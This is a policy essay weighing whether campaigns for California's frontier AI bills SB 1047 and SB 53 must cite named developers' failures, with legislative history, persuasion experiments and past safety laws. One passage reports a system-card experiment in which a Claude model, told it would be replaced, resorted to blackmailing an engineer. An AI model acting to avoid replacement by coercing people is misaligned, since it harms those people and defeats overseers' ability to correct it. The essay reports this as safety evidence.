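# Whether campaigns for frontier AI laws need to cite named developers' failures

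## What the objection says and what would prove it

A frontier AI law puts safety duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually identify those companies by annual revenue and the computing power used to train a model, so the duties apply to every developer above the thresholds, and the statute doesn't name any of them. California's legislature has passed two such bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025.

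Someone who wants AI developers to behave more safely can ask for a frontier AI law, or can criticize particular developers, for example for breaking a safety promise or for releasing a powerful model without the test results outsiders need to judge it. Choosing which developer to criticize is uncomfortable, because a campaigner who singles out one company may seem to favor its rivals or may pick the wrong company. A law that binds all developers seems to make that choice unnecessary.

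The objection is that the choice comes back as soon as the campaigner walks into a legislature. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The problem premise: legislators act on demonstrated problems.
2. The misconduct premise: for frontier AI, the demonstration must be misconduct by a developer.
3. The authorship premise: misconduct has an author.
4. The naming conclusion: a campaign for a frontier AI law must therefore name a developer and say what it did wrong.

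A named failure is an accusation that a developer, identified by name, broke a promise, a rule or a reasonable standard of safety.

Opponents of these bills give the problem premise some support. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained in 2025 that SB 53 would make developers prepare for hypothetical risks instead of "actual, demonstrable harms". Its letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that legislative staff wrote before a hearing. The same analysis gives the case for acting sooner by quoting the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to that report, early measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but a government that waits for strong evidence may act too late. Older safety laws in other industries also bear on this premise,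 since some followed a disaster and others may not have.

The misconduct premise is much more open to challenge. A campaigner can show that a problem exists without showing that anyone behaved badly. A hazard argument bases the case for a law on what the technology could do, whoever builds it. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm or near miss, can push a problem up the political agenda even if nobody was at fault. SB 1047 fits the premise poorly because it aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). No developer could have misused a model that nobody had built. A campaigner might cite a developer's misconduct with an earlier model as a sign of what was coming, but supporters had to find most of their case elsewhere. The main evidence on this premise is what they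 found in the committee papers and in developers' own test reports.

The authorship premise is hard to dispute, except that an entire industry may share a bad practice. The inference from it to the naming conclusion is weaker, because a witness can describe what a company did without naming it. Even if somebody has to name the company, a journalist, a former employee or a legislator can do so instead of the campaign. The former OpenAI employees who took part in the SB 1047 debate are relevant here, as are the 2025 complaints about models released without safety documents.

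### Three meanings of "requires"

The claim that a frontier AI law "requires" a named failure can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

On the necessity reading, no such law passes unless somebody has accused a developer by name. A single enacted law would refute this if its record contained no such accusation in the committee analyses, the hearings, the floor debates, the supporters' letters or the governor's statement. That record would show that supporters won without putting a named failure in front of the legislature, which is what a campaigner drafting a letter to a committee needs to know. It would not rule out that misconduct influenced some legislators, because a senator may have read about a scandal and voted accordingly without ever mentioning it.

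The weaker, odds reading is that a named failure makes passage more likely. No single law can refute that. The evidence against it would be that comparable bills did no better with a named failure than without one, and that no vote, amendment or signature can be traced to such a failure. There are few bills to compare, and they differ in other ways. SB 53 became law where SB 1047 had not, but it required much less and followed an expert report that Newsom had commissioned, so its passage cannot simply be credited to developers' failures in the year between. A legislator's statement that a particular failure changed her vote would be better evidence, as would a clause that closes a gap a named developer had used.

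The inevitability reading is that accusations come out in debate whatever campaigners intend, because reporters, witnesses and opponents raise them. It would be refuted if a developer's misconduct was public knowledge and a bill still went from introduction to signature without anyone in the debate mentioning it. Finding developers' names throughout the record would not be enough to confirm this reading, since most of them may be there for other reasons.

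A campaigner has to choose a developer to name only if the necessity reading is true. If the odds reading is true, naming one is a tactic to be weighed against its drawbacks. If the inevitability reading is true, someone else will choose one, and the campaigner should have an answer ready.

### The two California bills

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both bills. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, had three sponsors, which in California are outside organizations that back a bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2024 version mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times the computing power behind any model at the time,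 at a cost above $100 million. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, guard the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside audits would have begun in 2028, and a new state body would have overseen the system. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed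 by Silicon Valley* (2024).

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops most of the rest. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million including their affiliates. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments. All frontier developers must report critical safety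 incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. It adds no new liability for harm that an AI system causes, as Senator Scott Wiener's office noted in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release issued while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

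People can bring up a developer at several stages between a California bill's introduction and its signing. The bill first goes to one or more policy committees, whose staff write an analysis that gives the arguments on each side and lists the organizations for and against. A floor vote follows. Most bills need 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. The second house then repeats the process with its own policy committees, appropriations committee and floor vote, as the California Budget & Policy Center explains. If it amends the bill, the first house must vote again to concur. The governor can sign the bill, let it become law unsigned or veto it. The governor generally has 12 days to act, but 30 for the many bills that arrive at the end of a session, Micheli (2024) notes in *CA Legislative Explainer*. A two-thirds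 vote in both houses can override a veto.

### What developers had already promised

Both campaigns relied on voluntary commitments, the non-binding safety promises that developers have made to governments. Developers made one set at the White House in 2023, and a coalition that included The Future Society told the Assembly that SB 1047 built on it. Sixteen companies signed another set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories, and Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai among the others. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies pledged not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Leading developers that had not yet published a safety framework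 were to do so before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records other organizations that joined later, up to February 2025.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. A system card, or model card, is published with a particular model and reports its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained in 2025 that these cards vary so widely in detail that some models can look safer than others when they are not. SB 53 requires large developers to publish both kinds of information, and a system card that contains the required material counts as the transparency report the law requires.

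The codification argument follows from this. It holds that developers have already promised these measures, so a law only makes the promises binding. After the SB 1047 veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted him as saying that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", but he did not accuse any company of breaking one.

The same promises can also help a campaigner who does want to accuse a developer. Before the first frontier AI law takes effect, a developer may have no statute to break. According to the discussion of whistleblowers in the expert report behind SB 53, a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy might not break any existing law. A critic then has to appeal either to a reasonable standard of care, which the company can dispute, or to something the company promised. A promise to publish a document by a certain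 date is among the easiest to check.

### How a developer's name enters a debate

A search for company names in the papers on these bills turns up plenty, and most of them have nothing to do with misconduct. The names appear in four roles:

- As the accused. Somebody says that the developer broke a promise, a rule or a reasonable standard. Only this role makes a named failure.
- As a source of own-disclosure evidence. Somebody cites the developer's published test results or warnings to show that a danger is real.
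- As a lobbyist. The developer supports or opposes the bill, or asks for changes to it.
- As an example of coverage. Somebody uses the developer to show whom the law would bind, or whom it would miss.

Evidence from a developer's own disclosures is the easiest to mistake for an accusation. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reported that the model had passed an early warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee then explained why the bill should require developers to publish such thresholds, and Wiener agreed to the change. In this account, Google and OpenAI had done nothing wrong, because they had published the kind of information the committee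 wanted all developers to publish.

A harder case in the same analysis comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. In an experiment, researchers told the model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model resorted to blackmail. The story is unflattering to Anthropic, but its classification depends on the speaker's purpose. The committee cited it to show that loss of control is a serious concern, so it counts as own-disclosure evidence. If a witness had cited it to argue that Anthropic should never have released the model, Anthropic would be the accused.

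Lobbying is hard to see in the committee papers alone. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are missing from the lists of registered supporters and opponents in the committee's 2024 and 2025 analyses, while trade associations such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress appear in both. The companies do appear in other sources. For example, Google thanked Newsom in a statement after he vetoed SB 1047, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

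Both sides have used coverage examples. In 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether OpenAI could escape SB 1047 by buying the computing cluster on which it trained its next model, and rewrote the definition of "developer" to close the loophole. A year later the California Chamber of Commerce cited the Chinese company DeepSeek to argue that SB 53 would leave out small developers with powerful models. People making the codification argument also name companies in this way. Senator Scott Wiener's office listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made voluntary commitments, to show that the bill asked for little they had not already accepted.

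The fifth case is an unnamed reference, which cites a real case of misconduct but leaves out the developer's name, as in "a large AI developer". A general statement about the industry does not qualify. For example, the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote in support of SB 53 that large developers themselves warn of serious risks, which alleges no misconduct. The enacted law comes closer. Its findings state that the major developers have published safety frameworks, but that "not all developers" report consistently or sufficiently. The findings give no date, model or incident, but they do fault some developers. If a legislator accepts such a statement as proof of a problem without needing to know which developers fall short, the objection fails at its last step even if all three of its premises are true.

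## Safety laws won before 2024, with and without a named offender

Legislatures regulated drugs, accounting, oil tankers and chemicals long before anyone proposed a frontier AI law. Some of those laws followed a scandal tied to a named company. Political scientists have a well-known account of why that happens, but that account doesn't require an offender.

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the account from interviews with people who worked on American health and transportation policy. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people argue over which conditions deserve the government's attention. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine solutions, sometimes years before there is demand for them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and the balance of power. A law becomes likely when the three streams meet, a moment Kingdon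 called a policy window.

Problems come to attention mainly through a change in an indicator, such as a rise in deaths, or through a focusing event. A company's misconduct can add to the problem stream, but it can't supply a workable bill or a majority. Anyone who credits a scandal with a law therefore has to ask what was already present in the policy and political streams.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined such events more systematically, using natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most changed which issues dominated their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters lead to new policy. The earthquakes and hurricanes had no offender at the start, although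 someone may later take the blame for weak buildings or a slow rescue.

Attention does not guarantee a law, even when the offender is obvious. According to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, focusing events have different effects at different times and in different fields. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the reactor's operator was publicly known, but Congress passed no comprehensive new reactor safety law. Most changes came from the existing regulator, which tightened its rules, and from the industry, which set up its own inspection body.

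The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 did lead to a law. Congress had debated oil spill bills since the 1970s without agreeing on one. According to student notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare on another of Birkland's articles, government, industry and environmentalists came together on the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 only after the largest oil spill in the nation's history. One clause of the act describes Exxon's ship without naming it, barring from Prince William Sound any tanker that spilled more than a million gallons after March 22, 1989, two days before the accident.

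### What stories do to legislators

Experiments on legislators give little support to the advice, often taught to advocates, that a good story persuades legislators better than statistics do. If the advice were right, a named failure would have an advantage over a hazard argument, because it comes with characters and a plot.

For *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support* (2015), Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach invited more than 7,300 American state legislators to an online experiment in 2012, and 496 completed it. The subject was food deserts, poor neighborhoods without a supermarket nearby. Some legislators read about Jason, a Philadelphia boy struggling with his weight, and others read a nearly identical story about the city's children in general. Half of each group also saw a map of food deserts across the United States. A control group read nothing. None of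 the four messages produced significantly more support for the policies than the control group showed.

Readers who saw only the story about Jason also wrote more counterarguments, an average of 0.46 each compared with roughly 0.2 in the other three groups. One legislator wrote, "I doubt the location of a supermarket is going to fix Jason's problem." Adding the map removed the difference, which fits the researchers' prediction that legislators would dismiss a single case as unusual unless they could see how common the problem was.

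A campaigner who cites one AI developer's failure may get the same reply. A legislator can say that if only one company misbehaved, that company should be dealt with and its competitors don't need a new law. Evidence about the rest of the industry would then serve the same purpose as the map did for Jason. This extrapolates from obesity policy, but it bears directly on whether a single named failure can win support for a law that binds every developer.

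*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment on childcare, run in 2019 with 623 state legislators in the final sample. One group read about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who couldn't find affordable care for their two children. A second group read the policy argument without the couple, a third read both, and a fourth read nothing. The story did not raise support for the policies. Compared with reading nothing, it also lowered legislators' stated willingness to act on them, such as by introducing the policy for debate, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. That drop only just reached statistical significance (p = .044), so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the story did not raise support.

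The same messages had worked on the general public that fall. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators may be more skeptical because they have to allocate money, have often already voted on the issue and use stories strategically themselves. A campaign that moves voters by naming a company may therefore fail to persuade legislators with the same material, though it could still influence them indirectly, since they listen to constituents.

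Local officials didn't favor stories either. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* describes a trial in which 331 officials each received one of four obesity briefs, with or without a story and with or without a risk-based framing. They rated no version significantly higher than the others. When asked how they chose which issues to work on, 92 percent called local data important or very important, and the same share said so of constituents' needs and opinions.

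Data can also fail to engage legislators or have unintended effects. Purtle and Nelson's *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* found that state-specific economic evidence led more Democratic legislators to open an email about behavioral health, but not more Republicans. It had no effect on whether recipients clicked through to the policy brief. *Unintended consequences of disseminating behavioral health evidence* reported a small experiment in which legislators and their staff read a brief on the effects of adverse childhood experiences. The statistics accused nobody by name, but 61.2 percent of those who saw data from their own state called parents "very much to blame" for the consequences, compared with 37.1 percent of those who saw national data.

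These experiments have limits that matter here. Fewer than one in ten of the invited state legislators took part in the two story experiments, and Democrats were overrepresented in both. The characters needed help, but no company had wronged them. The outcomes were mostly ratings and stated intentions. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* describes a 2011 trial by Brownson and colleagues with a similar design. The researchers emailed legislators, their staff and executive officials one of four briefs on breast cancer screening, built around either a story or data, and asked how understandable it was, but a legislator can understand a brief and still vote against the bill.

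### Reactions to an identified wrongdoer

*The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) bears more directly on the choice between naming an offender and leaving it unnamed. It found that people punish an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an unidentified one, even when the identification reveals nothing meaningful about the person. Participants' self-reported anger accounted for the effect.

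*The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, by Blanke and Twardawski, studied players in an economic game, not legislators voting on a bill. Each player could share money with the group, which benefited everyone, or keep it and profit at the others' expense. Players who had shared could then pay to punish those who had not. The punishers had therefore lost money to the players they punished.

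Uninvolved observers, by contrast, have often been more lenient toward identified offenders. According to Blanke and Twardawski, Baron and Ritov expected in 2009 that people would treat identified offenders more harshly, but found that they treated them more mildly. In 2017 Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues found the same for minor offenses such as littering. In a 2019 study of sexual harassment accusations, Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir found that people judged an identified offender more favorably and were less willing to support disciplinary action or criminal charges.

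The observer's position is a possible explanation. In a 2011 study by Kogut, participants who took the victim's perspective wanted to punish an identified offender more than an unidentified one. Those who took the offender's perspective, or were assigned no perspective, wanted to punish the identified offender less. Blanke and Twardawski proposed an experiment to compare victims and observers directly, but their paper contains only a plan, which Peer Community in Registered Reports accepted before any data existed.

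A legislator who hears about a developer's broken promise is usually an observer, so if these findings carried over, naming the developer could make her more lenient. They may not carry over, because learning someone's name and age can arouse sympathy in a way that learning a corporation's name probably doesn't, and because voting for a rule that binds a whole industry is different from punishing one member of it. Either way, this psychology research gives campaigners no good reason to expect that naming a company will win votes.

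### Five laws compared

The historical record at least involves real votes. Three of the five cases below had a named offender, while the Montreal Protocol and Britain's embryo law did not depend on one. The protocol is a treaty, and the British act dealt with ethics as much as safety, but both restricted a technology before anyone had fully demonstrated the harm.

| Law | Earlier proposal or step | Event | Adopted |
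|---|---|---|---|
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Senate bill, 1933 | Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, fall 1937 | June 1938 |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Proposed limits on auditors, 2000 | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001; WorldCom's disclosure, June 2002 | July 2002 |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Ballot initiative, 2017 | Cambridge Analytica reports, March 2018 | June 2018 |
| Montreal Protocol | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | September 1987 |
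| UK Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act | Expert committee's report, 1984 | No scandal | November 1990 |

The drug law is the clearest example of a named company's failure changing a bill. The S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No rule required such testing, and federal officials could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

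The Senate had already passed a version of a new drug bill in March 1937. The deaths helped the bill pass the House and led Congress to add a requirement that manufacturers submit evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration before selling it, which Massengill had not had to do.

Scandals at named companies won votes for Sarbanes-Oxley, which tightened the rules on corporate accounts and auditors. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed strict limits on the consulting work that accounting firms could sell to companies they audited, but it settled for weaker rules after the firms objected. After Enron collapsed amid accounting fraud, the House passed a fairly mild bill by 334 to 90 in April 2002, and a Senate committee approved a stricter one by 17 to 4 in June. A week later the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed that it had misstated billions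 of dollars in expenses, and in July the full Senate passed the stricter bill 97 to 0.

Enron was only part of the cause. The House passed its milder version more than four months after Enron's bankruptcy, and near-unanimous support for a stronger bill came only after WorldCom's disclosure, with the stock market falling and an election approaching. WorldCom also made it harder to describe Enron as an exception.

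California's privacy law depended heavily on a deadline. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had started a ballot initiative on consumer privacy before the public learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In April 2018, Facebook stopped funding the campaign against the initiative. Mactaggart collected enough signatures, then offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28. Legislators rewrote an existing bill and passed it without a dissenting vote on the day of the deadline, and the governor signed it within hours.

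The scandal probably helped the campaign gather signatures and weakened the opposition. But many legislators and businesses also preferred a statute because it would be easier to amend than an initiative, so the June votes don't measure anger at Cambridge Analytica. The law's findings name the firm and cite its misuse of personal data. They don't mention Facebook, which was the kind of company the law would regulate but was less well known as an offender than Cambridge Analytica.

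The Montreal Protocol cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The report drew attention to the problem, but there was no individual culprit, and the companies that made CFCs had been selling a legal and useful product. Governments agreed to the protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss. The US Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 in March 1988.

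DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came under pressure by name after governments had agreed on the treaty. In the 1970s it had promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Three senators reminded the company of this promise in early 1988, and it refused to stop. A scientific panel then reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well, and later that March DuPont announced that it would phase out production. The new evidence, rather than the senators' reminder, may have changed the company's mind.

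Britain's 1990 embryo law began with an expert committee. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in 1978, and four years later the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what rules the technology needed. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilization. Two professional bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme the next year, and the 1990 act made licensing a legal requirement. No clinic's misconduct prompted the law. Many scientists supported it as a better alternative to the complete ban on embryo research that some members of Parliament wanted.

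The treaty and the embryo law are evidence that legislators can act without waiting for misconduct, but they don't show that precaution is easy. Thirteen years passed between the chemists' warning and the Montreal Protocol, and six between the Warnock report and the British act. Each also had an advantage that a campaign can't simply create. Governments had come to take the hazard behind the treaty seriously, and many of the people the embryo law would regulate preferred the experts' plan to the alternative.

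### Scandals that did not lead to laws

These five cases can't show how often naming an offender works, because all five produced laws. A fair estimate would also have to count scandals that produced no law, and bills that passed or failed without any scandal. Historians of a law reasonably begin with the disaster that preceded it, but similar disasters that led to no law are easy to forget because they don't appear in such histories.

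Some campaigns that eventually won a law had earlier named offenders with little effect. In 1933, Food and Drug Administration officials assembled an exhibit of dangerous products that the old law could not keep off the market, including Lash Lure, an eyelash dye that had blinded a user. Supporters of the drug bill therefore had named products and identifiable victims from the start, yet Congress did not pass the bill for another five years. Someone who looked only at the months after Elixir Sulfanilamide would miss this delay and conclude that a named offender brings quick action.

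The Cambridge Analytica scandal allows a better comparison because Congress and California's legislature faced it at the same time. Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, over two days in April 2018 but passed no general privacy law in response. California passed one in June. The accused companies were the same in both places, so naming them can't explain the difference. California already had a drafted proposal with enough signatures to reach the ballot, and legislators had a deadline for replacing it. In Kingdon's terms, Washington and Sacramento had much the same problem stream but different policy and politics streams.

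The same bias may also make laws without a named offender look easier to win than they are, because successes like the Montreal Protocol are visible while a precautionary bill that dies in committee leaves even less of a record than a scandal that changes nothing. Birkland avoids part of this problem by starting with a set of disasters and following each one to its outcome, which includes those that led to no change. This method still misses bills that no disaster affected.

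## SB 1047 in committee, February to August 2024

Supporters of SB 1047 had no accident or victims to bring before a committee, so they based their arguments on what future models might do and what developers had already promised.

Work on the bill began long before Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. He told the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2 that he and his staff had held hundreds of conversations since early 2023 with people in the AI industry, universities and policy groups, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). In September 2023 he introduced a detailed outline as a separate bill to invite criticism, but he said he received little until the following spring.

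### The hazard argument

The sponsors' case appears most fully in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis that staff wrote for a hearing on April 2. Put together from Wiener's explanation and the sponsors' letters, the hazard argument runs:

1. AI models generally perform better when developers train them with more computing power, but nobody can predict exactly which abilities will improve.
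2. The bill covered only models larger than any that developers had yet trained.
3. Tests of existing models had found warning signs, though not the dangerous capabilities themselves.
4. Without testing, nobody could rule out that the next generation would help someone build a weapon or attack critical infrastructure.
5. Such harms would be too severe to wait for, so developers should have to test for them before release.

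No step depends on a developer having behaved badly.

For the third step, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund relied on METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had tested early versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR had warned that developers now needed to check whether systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4 could copy themselves autonomously or cause catastrophic harm, since it was "no longer obvious that they won't be able to". METR named the two products as a point of comparison, and the example reflects rather well on their makers, since METR had been able to test their models.

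The fund's letter also mentioned recent demonstrations of AI agents that could write code and take hundreds of actions without human oversight. Its other items were a warning from the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission that unchecked AI could lead to a financial meltdown, and a call from a group of American and Chinese scientists for "red lines" around some kinds of AI development.

The last two steps relied mostly on expert opinion. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

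Hinton and Bengio also endorsed the bill itself. Hinton recalled that when he was training the forerunners of today's AI systems forty years earlier, neither he nor anyone else would have predicted how far the technology would come. He called the risks "very real" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio wrote that sufficiently capable systems could pose "meaningful risks to democracies and public safety" and that developers should test them and take appropriate precautions. Neither man mentioned a company or an incident. Their statements added no test results to METR's and mattered because of who made them.

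The legislature had already considered the idea that AI might be catastrophic. In 2018 it endorsed the Asilomar Principles, guidelines that researchers and philosophers drew up at a conference the year before. One of the principles says that AI's risks may be catastrophic or existential. Senate staff quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that waiting was dangerous because rules written after concrete harms appeared would almost certainly come too late.

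Even staff sympathetic to the bill were unsure how dangerous the models it covered would be. In its June analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm as the bill defined it, and answered, "Possible, but unlikely." It added that models above the bill's threshold might turn out to be "completely harmless". It proposed letting a new state body adjust the computing threshold from 2027 as evidence came in. The committee still recommended a stronger bill, so it was probably not waiting for proof of harm or wrongdoing.

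One sponsor, Economic Security California Action, did complain about named companies. It wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and that their other businesses allowed them to favor some competitors over others through pricing and deals. This is the nearest thing to an accusation in the sponsors' letters, but it concerns market power. The sponsor did not allege an unsafe release or a broken safety promise, so the complaint does not cite a safety failure by a named developer. It was made in support of a clause that would have required fair and transparent prices for computing power and access to models. The sponsor was evidently willing to name companies when its argument needed it.

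### The codification argument

Senate staff presented the argument from AI's hazards alongside the argument that the bill would write companies' existing promises into law. They listed the seven companies that had announced voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those companies had promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They had also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model. Staff concluded that the companies the bill would regulate had already committed to similar safeguards.

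The analysis also quoted testimony that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. He said it was vital for companies working on the most powerful models to follow safety requirements, including internal and external testing. He added that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. Staff used OpenAI's conduct as proof that a developer could do what the bill would require.

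This argument rested on public documents that any legislator could check, unlike the most important steps of the hazard argument. But a company that accepts a measure as a promise may still object to it as a legal duty with penalties, which limits what the documents prove. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made roughly this point when they wrote that the bill went further than any voluntary commitment, federal guidance or foreign law.

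If developers already do what the bill would codify, its supporters also have to explain why a law is needed. Two answers given at the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on June 18 hold even if no company has broken a promise, although this is where a campaigner might most expect to need a named failure. Wiener said that even if every company fully intended to keep its word, "we don't know who's going to be running these companies tomorrow", or how much pressure for profit they would face. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action said that relying on voluntary commitments would punish responsible companies, which would fall behind in a race.

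### Who spoke on June 18, and whom they named

Each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each, according to CalMatters' transcript of that hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Wiener presented the bill. His witnesses were Kagan, who had also founded an AI startup, and Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, came to answer technical questions and said METR took no position on legislation.

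Kagan made the hazard argument by describing AI that could knock out California's electric grid or cause another pandemic. He called these "risks that current models do not pose but the next generation may", and objected to waiting for an "AI Chernobyl or Three Mile Island".

The table counts the developers that each of the four named and the role in which each name appeared.

| Speaker | Accused | Source of evidence | Lobbyist | Example of coverage |
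|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, the bill's author | 0 | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| Revanur, Encode Justice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kagan, Economic Security California Action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (Google, Meta, OpenAI) |
| Painter, METR (no position) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wiener named OpenAI and Anthropic only to explain that METR had worked with them on safety testing, so "source of evidence" describes his mention only loosely. Kagan named three companies because they had made promises in Seoul the month before. The opposing witnesses named no developer. Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, made the only other reference to a developer when he joked that he had almost asked ChatGPT to summarize the committee's long analysis.

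These counts cover only June 18. Witnesses may have accused a developer at the bill's other hearings, including those of the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 2 and the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2. The Senate staff analysis from April shows much the same pattern. It names all seven White House signatories, but neither the staff nor the supporters they quote accuse any signatory of a safety failure.

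Revanur came closest to an accusation on June 18, when she said that "trust in the largest AI companies crumbles" and that they were racing to release more powerful models "without regard for the large-scale risks". She was alleging misconduct, but her statement doesn't count even as an unnamed reference because it specifies no company, date or model. She also said that "Big tech" was fighting the bill through fearmongering, again without naming a company.

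The committee's analysis opened with a more specific complaint, an open letter that current and former OpenAI employees had published that month. Nobody mentioned the letter during the hearing on the bill.

### "Speculative fiction"

Chamber of Progress made the bluntest attack on the hazard argument. It wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok" and that the nightmare scenarios behind the bill had "no basis in reality".

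Senate staff replied that the charge contradicted what industry leaders and leading academics had said in public, citing the extinction statement and the endorsements from Hinton and Bengio. This evidence shows that many well-informed people, including the heads of three leading developers, took the danger seriously, but not that the danger was real. An opponent could still say that nobody had demonstrated it. The executives' signatures were nevertheless useful evidence against a trade association, because it is hard to dismiss a fear as fiction when leaders of the industry have publicly endorsed it.

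METR's tests, though limited, addressed the charge of speculation more directly than evidence of misconduct could have, because the charge was about the size of the hazard. If supporters had shown that a developer broke a promise about GPT-4, that would have been a reason to distrust the developer, but not evidence that a future model could help someone build a biological weapon.

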